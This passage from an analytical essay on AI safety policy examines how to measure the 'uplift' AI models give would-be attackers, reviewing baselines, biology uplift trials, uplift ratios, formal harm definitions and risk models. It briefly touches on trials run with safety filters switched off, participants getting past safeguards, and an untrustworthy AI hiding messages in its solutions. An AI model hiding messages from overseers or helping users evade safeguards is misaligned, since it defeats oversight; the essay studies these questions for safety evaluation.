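This is close to a rule about uplift, but it has no explicit baseline. The policy relies on how detailed and usable the answer is. Detail is a fair guide to what an answer adds, because general facts are usually easier to find than working instructions. But a model that relies on it might withhold a detailed procedure that is in standard textbooks, or give a one-word hint that saves an expert a year of work. Output A only repeats a public leaflet, but it contains a specific digit of the code, so a grader who relies on detail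 could rate it worse than a vague remark that helps the burglar more.

The policy also deliberately departs from uplift when a user states a clear intention to do harm. The model should then refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. That may be a good rule, but it needs a justification other than the information the text adds.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some that only looked dangerous. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new method was about as safe as the one trained with the old method, and its safe answers scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

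They then compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 and found that GPT-5 did better on both safety and helpfulness. Among the answers that a grader judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, against 42.7% of o3's. These percentages measure how severe the failures were, not how often they happened. The two models also differed in many ways besides safety training, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the method than the controlled one.

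Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic graders. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of answers from the controlled safe-completion model as safe, against 87% for its counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties.

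These are good results for a method of writing safer answers, but the graders and reviewers judged only the text, and nobody checked what a reader could do with it. The training reward also depends on one prompt and one final answer, so it doesn't directly protect against someone who collects permissible pieces in separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues' work on leakage was meant to address that case.

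### When the baseline moves

Hansen's letter suddenly changed how much Morland's article would add to what was already public. Each AI company's releases likewise change the baseline for the others, so a rule that subtracts whatever is currently available can permit almost anything if it is released in small steps.

Suppose 1% of burglars can open a certain lock in an afternoon without AI, and each new model raises that share by 2 percentage points. Companies have agreed to hold back any model that adds more than 5 points. If they compare each model with the one before it, every release passes because it adds only 2 points. After ten releases, 21% of burglars can open the lock, and no company has broken the rule. If the companies had compared each model with the 1% baseline instead, the third release would have failed because the increase had reached 6 points.

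Refusing to count rival models also has a drawback. Suppose the tenth model is a free download. A company that compares its model with what burglars could do without AI must still hold back an equally capable model, or at least block its answers about locks, even though every burglar can use the free one. This deprives honest customers of the model or its answers without making the lock any safer. The refusals criticized on bede.im were a small example.

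People have defended three baselines, often without comparing them.

A *current baseline* counts everything available today, including other models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that studies of downloadable models should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add beyond that from closed models and existing technology such as search engines. Amazon's threshold, which subtracts publicly available tools, also seems to use a current baseline. The main argument for this baseline is that it measures what a decision will change, since withholding a model does no good if it adds nothing to what burglars already have.

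An *AI-free baseline* counts books, websites and experts, but not other AI models. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, compared the risk of misuse with a baseline of search engines and textbooks. SB 53 comes close to this approach because it doesn't count foundation models as sources, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a similar baseline. An AI-free baseline measures what AI as a whole has added, so companies can't weaken it by releasing models. But it is getting harder to apply because AI now writes many web pages and search engines often answer with AI-generated summaries.

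A *frozen baseline* counts what was available on a fixed date, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline. It also does not erode, and it lets a company compare this year's model with last year's on the same scale. Its weakness is that it ignores later growth in ordinary knowledge. If a journal published a method in 2024, a model that repeats it adds information relative to 2021, even though a reader could now find the method in a good library. Testing against a frozen baseline is also awkward, since nobody can recruit participants who have only the internet of 2021.

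A company can set its thresholds against one baseline and base an exception on another. In their 2025 documents, OpenAI and Anthropic each allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

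The danger is clearest when two companies decide at the same time whether to release models that could help a burglar open the lock. If each expects the other to release, each can correctly calculate that its own model adds nothing. Both then release and the burglar gets in, though the lock would have stayed shut if both had held back. The calculation is correct for each company but useless for deciding what the two should do together. For the same reason, a person responsible for one of the two fires can't use the other fire as an excuse.

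Much of the disagreement may come from using one baseline for two decisions. A current baseline suits deciding whether to refuse a particular question today, because a pointless refusal immediately harms honest users. An AI-free or frozen baseline suits deciding whether a new model needs strong safeguards at all, because that decision affects what will be available later.

It might also help to treat sources that someone can withdraw differently from sources that nobody can. A company can repair or switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, so if two rivals each count the other's chatbot as permanently available, both have an excuse to leave the problem alone. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, just as nobody could recall Hansen's letter, so treating it as recallable doesn't protect anyone. SB 1047 would have drawn the line by size and cost. It would have counted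 a small chatbot as a public source even if its owner could switch it off, and excluded a very large model even if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

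## Trials that measure uplift against an internet control group

Laws and company rules refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help without specifying how to test whether a model gives it. The most direct test is a trial in which researchers give some participants an AI model and the others only the internet, then count how many in each group succeed at a task.

For the second lock, whose code follows from a published rule, researchers might give 200 novices a lock each and an afternoon to open it. Everyone may search the internet, and a random half also get a chatbot. The half without the chatbot are the *control group*. Suppose 2 of the 100 people in the control group open their locks, perhaps because they know how to program, and 60 of the 100 with the chatbot do. The uplift is 58 percentage points. The researchers don't have to list what the novices knew or estimate how likely they thought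 each code was, because the control group shows what people can do with the baseline alone.

Such a trial specifies all four parts of the definition. The recruits are the reader, the resources the control group may use are the baseline, the task is the target capability, and the difference in success rates is the measure. Researchers call a safe task that stands in for a weapon a *proxy task*.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

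*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some biology.

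After all participants had taken a four-hour course in using language models, a random draw assigned 77 to the group with models and 76 to the control group. The group with models could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

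The main result depended on three of the five tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. Together, these three stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but there were so few successes that the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models that cut the success rate to a quarter and with models that more than double it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that. (At the control group's actual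 success rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.)

The individual tasks are more informative. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

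A statistical model pooling all five tasks estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned analysis.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for mid-2025 models, though a modest benefit fits the evidence better than no benefit.

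The participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish, so someone who passed every task might still be unable to produce a virus alone. But more skilful users of AI might have gained more than these novices did, since 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Practice alone may not be enough, because the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

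### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, found much larger gains on work done at a desk. The trial had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long design or coding task, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours.

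Novices with models were roughly 3.4 times as accurate as those without, at just over 17% compared with about 5%, which is a large difference. The headline result says they were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that wording. But 4.16 is presumably a ratio of odds, since its interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for a ratio of odds. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

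Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, they scored 27.7% and the control group scored 5.1%. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%.

On the eighth set, a long virology problem, everyone received the published paper on which the problem was based. The novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that handing out the paper removed much of what the models could have added. If so, one document in the baseline can eliminate uplift, just as output A adds nothing for a reader who already owns the leaflet. But the evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help.

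The written and multiple-choice results depend on only ten people. All the participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found test questions posted online, although the researchers ended one test early to limit this.

### Manual skill and wrong advice

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is the natural way to reconcile the two results, since a novice can copy a correct answer from a screen but needs practice to acquire an experienced technician's manual skill.

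But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle in the laboratory. They concentrated on the planning stage of the DNA task, which requires only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as requesting the right ones. Only 12 people went on to finish the task, so most failures had seemed to come from a lack of manual skill.

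However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method, which leaves 29 people whose plan could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been 41%, not the 21% that the original count implies.

Nobody can know how many of the other 31 would have failed even with a correct plan. Still, the models frequently gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so the laboratory result is poor evidence about current models. The result also shows an advantage of trials over measures that look only for correct information. A model can give right and wrong advice in the same conversation, and the success rate reflects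 the combined effect without anyone having to score each answer.

Neither trial gave the same people both a written test and the matching laboratory task. The gap between the two results therefore reflects differences in participants and tasks, as well as the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues want all trials to report an uplift ratio, U, so that people can compare the results. U is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, who can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. The table gives U and the difference between the two performances for six results from the two trials.

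| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference (percentage points) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 | 1.25 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| DNA design task on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long virology problem with the paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.92 |

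The Virology Capabilities Test has the highest ratio, but the design task has by far the largest difference. The rankings differ because the ratio doesn't measure how many more people succeed. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give U = 5, but if 1,000 people try the task, the first adds 40 successes and the second adds 600. A company that looked only at U would treat the two rises as equally serious.

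The ratio also has a ceiling, because a group's success rate cannot exceed 100%. More than half of the control group could grow cells, so U could not have exceeded 1.81 for that task even if everyone using the model had succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and they give U ≥ 5 as an example. U cannot reach 5 on a task that more than one in five people can already do without the model.

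Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U, which occurs when nobody succeeds unaided, as a warning sign of a new capability. This is sensible, but a trial can show only that nobody in the control group succeeded, not that nobody like them could. Suppose that 1% of novices can do a task with or without a model's help. In a trial as large as Active Site's, the control group would have no successes about 47% of the time, and the group with the model would have at least one about 54% of the time. About one trial in four would therefore produce an infinite U for a model that adds nothing.

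Reporting the difference and its interval alongside U would mostly solve this, since one success among 77 people is a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for larger trials, with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. When a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether they can rule out an effect large enough to matter.

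If the threshold is U ≥ 5, as in the example, the laboratory trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because its whole interval lies below 5. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that would help to inform policy. From a baseline of 6.6%, that rise would give a U of only 3.3. Two people could therefore agree about the result of a future trial but disagree about whether it was alarming, because one looked at the rise in percentage points and the other at the ratio.

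### What the AI can do without the person

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI alone, which gives each trial three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Comparing AI alone with people using AI shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on what the model wrote. A second ratio measures this by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better.

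In the computer-based study, this ratio was often below 1. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3% and the best model alone scored 49.2%, a ratio of 0.51. A novice who copied that model's answers would have scored nearly twice as high. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and very difficult test, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, a ratio of 1.32.

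Uplift may be low even when the model can give the correct answer, because some novices don't ask for it and others don't believe it. Uplift could therefore rise as people get better at using chatbots, even if the models' answers stayed the same, which is a problem for a definition of forbidden text based on uplift. Usable information avoids this problem because it assumes the best predictor in the family, but for the same reason it may overstate what a real novice would do with a text.

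### Testing whether a safe task predicts a dangerous one

Trials measure uplift on a proxy task, but a company wants to know how much its model would help someone build a weapon. WMDP's multiple-choice questions are a distant proxy and the laboratory tasks are a closer one, but being closer doesn't prove that a proxy predicts uplift in building a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether it does.

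1. Describe every task by 18 numbers, which rate features such as its complexity, the biology it requires and how easily someone could detect it.
2. Use these numbers to calculate how similar each proxy is to its target.
3. Measure uplift on both tasks in many such pairs, and see how well uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target.
4. Estimate from these results how likely a proxy is to be valid at each level of similarity.

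In their worked example, the proxy task is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target task is planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which the formula converts to an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But they made up the formula's coefficients for illustration. The same coefficients would give a proxy with zero similarity to its target a 68% chance of being valid, so these numbers aren't suitable for practical use.

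They also use two standards for a good proxy. In the main text, a proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks (R² above 0.25). In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which means the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The second standard seems far too low for a decision about weapons.

A harder problem is that the third step requires measuring uplift on the target, which nobody can ethically do if the target is dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues would start with pairs of safe tasks and later extend the result to the dangerous one. This is probably the best anyone can do, but it assumes that the same pattern holds for the dangerous task, which nobody has checked. For example, researchers could test whether success with practice locks predicts success with garden sheds, but the result might not extend to a bank vault,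 which also has guards and alarms that none of the safe tasks would include.

Even a perfect proxy would not show how much harm follows from a given uplift, and the only available evidence on that is people's judgement. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. If they are right, a U of 5 on the proxy does not mean five times the danger. But these are opinions about a hypothetical result, and most forecasters had overestimated how well the novices would do in the actual trial.

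### Company trials

Companies have run their own trials, usually with fewer people and less published detail. Two early studies from 2024 found little effect. OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to biological threats, and Vaccaro and colleagues calculate a U of 1.15, which was not significant. RAND, a research institute, had 15 teams plan attacks and also found no significant difference, with a U of 0.94.

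In Anthropic's later trials, U varied from one trial to another for the same model. In their survey of published trials, Vaccaro and colleagues list a U of 2.1 from the system card (the company's report on a new model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same model scored 1.5 and 1.32 in trials from two later system cards. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 in one trial and 1.82 in another. Some of the tasks differed, and most of the sample sizes are unpublished, so part of the variation may be chance. Both models would have met a threshold such as U ≥ 2 in one trial and fallen below it in another.

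Some recent trials use another AI model as the baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with 20 people without scientific education. Ten used Beam, a new downloadable model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing one. Everyone had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and an expert scored the plans. The average score was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

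Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't show what either model adds to a search engine. When nearly everyone fails, the results still limit how large the uplift could be, because people can't have gained more from a model than they achieved with it. The small sample is a bigger problem. If one of ten participants succeeds, the true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. A company worried about weapons should also care more about the person who scored 56 than about the average, and without a control group nobody can tell whether that person needed the model.

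Reflection AI chose a current baseline because it wanted to know whether releasing Beam would make things worse. That is a reasonable comparison for one release, but a series of such trials could miss uplift that accumulates in small steps.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a harmless pilot with the same kind of baseline. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training language models run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Measuring time is useful when everyone can eventually finish a task. With the second lock, for example, counting successes after a month would show no uplift.

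Many tests in recent system cards involve no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used in November 2026. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support and is tested on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Because the model could not have looked these results up, a good score would show that it can go beyond published findings. Vaccaro and colleagues would class this as a test of AI alone, and it can't show whether a person could use the predictions.

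In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology, which it explained as "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". This is a stricter standard than most trials apply, because a control group measures only what people found in the time they had, which may be much less than they could have found. In the imagined lock trial, 98 of the 100 people in the control group failed even though all the information needed to work out the code was on the internet.

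A trial must also specify which version of a model it covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different safeguards. The public form, Fable, refuses certain tasks in biology and computer security. Active Site switched such filters off, which is the right way to learn what a model could contribute but overstates what the public can get from the filtered version. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so the filters may have made little difference in 2025.

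### Keeping AI out of the control group

An internet control group is only a good baseline if its members don't use AI. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries on the participants' computers and on the network. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI tools for the study, in at most a quarter of the sessions. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. The researchers in the computer-based study told the control group to use a search setting without AI summaries, and recorded all use of the models on their own platform. They couldn't rule out chatbot use elsewhere, but thought it unlikely because most of those who did the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage and gained nothing from a high score.

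Secret use of AI by the control group makes uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose 5% of people succeed without a model and 17% with one, so the true U is 3.4. If 4 in 76 of the control group used models throughout, its success rate would rise to 5.6% and U would fall to 3.0. If half of them did, the control group would reach 11% and U would be 1.5. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the model had become less dangerous, when U had fallen because more of the control group were using models.

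Blocking AI completely creates the opposite problem, because a person who searches without AI summaries has less help than an ordinary member of the public. Active Site also stopped both groups from posting questions on forums, sending messages and studying at home, all of which a real novice can do. A chatbot may look more valuable in a trial than in ordinary life if it answers questions that participants could otherwise have asked a knowledgeable stranger.

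A filter can block a chatbot's website, but it can't easily identify an ordinary web page that someone wrote with a chatbot's help. As such pages multiply, even a carefully monitored control group will have access to some AI-written information. Trials in 2025 and 2026 could then give different values of U for the same model because the internet had changed. Researchers could give the control group a fixed library of old documents, or add a third group that uses ordinary search, including AI summaries. Doing both would show how much of the measured uplift depends on whether the baseline is frozen or current.

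### One result for tens of thousands of answers

Trials have an advantage over the mathematical measures because they record what people actually do. But each trial gives a result for a group of people using a whole model, and a company that wants to forbid particular outputs needs results for individual outputs.

People in the laboratory trial's AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Over 39 sessions, that is about 900 prompts each, or nearly 70,000 for the 77 participants. The main result was that four people completed the three tasks. Some answers may have saved someone a week and others may have delayed someone by a week, but the success rate doesn't show which. Even if uplift had been very large, the company would not have known which sentences to withhold.

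An average also hides differences between readers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that prior experience in biology changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but nearly all of them were beginners. The METR post calls for trials with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to define.

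Results also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting U for a new model from its scores on ordinary tests, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. That would save much time, but fitting the formula requires many comparable trials, and the published ones use different tasks and control groups. High test scores had also led experts to expect far more uplift in the laboratory than Active Site found.

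Transcripts can help identify which outputs made a difference. Rodriguez and colleagues used them to trace failures to wrong advice at one stage of one task, and the same approach could find the advice that helped. There would still be some doubt about whether the advice caused the success, because people who get a good answer have often asked a good question and might have succeeded without the answer.

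Researchers could remove that doubt by running a trial on a single answer. Everyone would get the same internet access, and a random half would also get the one-page answer. For output C this would be quick and cheap, because the people with the page would open the lock at once, while nearly everyone else would still be calculating at the end of the afternoon. But a chatbot writes a new answer for every question, and nobody can recruit 200 people to test each one before the user sees it.

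## Turning information gained into a safety specification

Trials are too slow to test single answers, but a proof could cover every answer a model might give. Guaranteed safe AI aims for proofs of this kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a design with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of anything the AI system puts out;
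- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

The specification takes the system's rule for choosing outputs, π, and the world model, m, and assigns the pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. For example, ψ could be the probability that a lock opens because of something a chatbot wrote, and the permitted range could be anything below 1%.

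The words "because of" are hard to formalize. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a formal specification against harming people needs formal definitions of both harm and causation, and that neither is easy to define in general. One of their hard cases is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts, so the world model would have to be very detailed. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

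They rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything humans might want, in every context). The written policy that OpenAI's graders apply to single answers seems to fit level 2, where a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language.

Later work from the same programme has not solved the chatbot case. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as a yes/no variable, H, whose probability could come from a fixed rule about which states of the world are harmful. This is enough to calculate risks, but somebody else has to supply the rule. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the original paper, calls the approach unpromising for safe chatbots because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally "seems intractable". The post recommends it for systems that scientists understand well,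 such as electrical grids and supply chains.

The same post also proposes a limit measured in bits, to restrict the messages an untrustworthy AI might hide in the details of its solutions. The verifier would demand proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which is a choice of at most one bit. This limits how much the AI can hide in its answer, but not how much the reader learns from it. For example, output C is the only correct code for the second lock. A chatbot that can only print C or stay silent has one bit of choice, but a burglar with a free afternoon gains 9.97 bits from C.

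### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer a formal definition of harm. They ask how much better off a person would have been if the AI had taken a *default action*, ā, instead of the action it took, a:

> h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{ 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) }

Here x is the situation, y is what happened, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. (The original uses an integral to allow for continuous outcomes.) U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" counts only cases in which the default would have been better, so a benefit in one case can't cancel a harm in another.

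Their example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Overall, 80% of patients survive under either treatment, but half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. Treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.1 compared with no treatment, while treatment 1 has none.

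With a lock, the owner is the person harmed, so let U be 1 if the lock stays shut and 0 if it opens. The expected harm of an answer is then the probability that the lock opens with the answer but would have stayed shut under the default.

This differs from uplift. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm, and a trial with a control group measures only that net change. The laboratory trial's main success rates were 5.2% with models and 6.6% without. Taken at face value, these rates are consistent with the models enabling nobody. They are also consistent with the models enabling all of the 5.2% and causing a different 6.6%, who would have succeeded alone, to fail. A company worried about the people its model enables would want to know which happened, but nobody can observe the same novice both with and without the model.

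The definition also needs a default action. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor. Chatbots have no such convention. The table shows the expected harm of output C under several defaults, for a burglar with one afternoon and one try. Suppose the company forbids any answer with an expected harm above 0.5.

| Default action | Chance that the lock opens under the default | Expected harm of C | Verdict |
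|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, after which the burglar guesses | 0.001 | 0.999 | Forbidden |
| A page of search results that 2% of burglars can use | 0.02 | 0.98 | Forbidden |
| The answer of a rival chatbot that is right nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | Allowed |
| The answer of a rival chatbot that is always right | 1 | 0 | Allowed |

The burglar can respond to silence, so it isn't a neutral default. If they would then ask the first rival, the lock opens nine times in ten after silence too, and the expected harm of C is 0.1. The figure of 0.999 holds only if the burglar in the world model can't ask anyone else. A designer who chooses a default action therefore still has to choose a baseline.

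Dalrymple and colleagues sketch another definition, which uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. An event causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Oddly, this definition can count a chatbot's refusal as harm. Suppose the second lock jams after one wrong try, and a trusting burglar asks our chatbot first and an always-correct rival second. If our chatbot refuses, the burglar gets the code from the rival and opens the lock. If it had printed the wrong code, D, the burglar would have jammed the lock. The refusal therefore meets both conditions. Excluding lies from the alternatives could fix this, but the specification would then have to list that exclusion too. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition just a starting point, and Richens and colleagues object that a closely related one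 can attribute harm to harmless actions.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sorts definitions of harm into two groups. Counterfactual definitions depend on whether the person would have been better off without the decision, and causal definitions depend on whether the decision was a cause of the harm. The two can give different results when two chatbots give a burglar the same code. The victim would have been no better off if only one chatbot had refused, but a causal definition may count both as causes, as with the two fires that merged. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) adds that even if we could perfectly calculate the harm to each person, we would still have to decide how to combine the harms to everyone affected.

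### Why bits are not harm

Instead of defining harm, a company might use the number of bits leaked as a proxy for it and limit that number. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can work well in normal situations and fail once a system optimises for it. The number of bits can also be a poor guide to harm even without optimisation.

Suppose a burglary takes five steps, the burglar has a 50% chance at each, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. An answer that raises one step to 90% raises the total to 5.6%. But if another step requires getting past a guard and nobody can do that, the total stays at zero no matter how much the burglar learns.

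Suppose the step is a choice between two methods that seem equally good, and the answer makes the burglar 90% sure of the right one. Glukhov and colleagues' measure gives 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.76 bits, whatever the other steps are like.

| The other four steps | Chance before | Chance after | Gain (percentage points) | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% each | 3.1% | 5.6% | 2.5 | 0.76 |
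| 90% each | 32.8% | 59.0% | 26.2 | 0.76 |
| One of them impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.76 |

The same table shows that if five answers each raise a different step from 50% to 90%, they add 2.5, 4.5, 8.1, 14.6 and 26.2 points in turn. A company that compared each answer with an unaided burglar's chance of success would score every one at 2.5 points and expect a total of 12.5, but the real total is 55.9.

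Some small hints matter a great deal. If a burglar would fail at a step only because he didn't know it existed, mentioning it might raise his chance of completing that step from zero to 50%, and his chance of completing the whole burglary from zero to 3.1%. A model trained to be as helpful as possible within a limit on bits might well learn to use those bits on hints like this.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. With 20 independent attempts, a 3.1% chance per attempt becomes a 47% chance of at least one success, and a 5.6% chance becomes 69%.

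### Where the probabilities for each step come from

Researchers at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, use this kind of arithmetic for real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of completing the steps of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimate a baseline for each factor, with little or no use of AI, and then estimate it again with AI.

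The baseline values come from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews each model. To test the review process, the researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, though it tested only one person.

The values with AI are guesses by experts, who take a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI, and suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain piece of malware. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range. They may revise their answers after discussing them, and a computer then combines the results by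 drawing many random values from the experts' ranges.

Nine experts did this for only one of the nine attack models. To scale up the estimates, Murray and colleagues had language models play the experts, and one human expert looked for implausible values. The language models' estimates were close to the humans' for step probabilities, but often lower for quantities such as the number of attackers, where the human experts disagreed most.

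Estimated risk with 2025 AI was above the baseline in seven of the nine models, and all four factors contributed to the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because the numbers depend so heavily on opinion. The breakdown into steps is more useful, because it shows which step limits the attackers and which estimates the experts dispute. But a verifier couldn't use these models to judge a paragraph, since the models link risk to a whole AI system's test scores.

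### What a verifier would need to know

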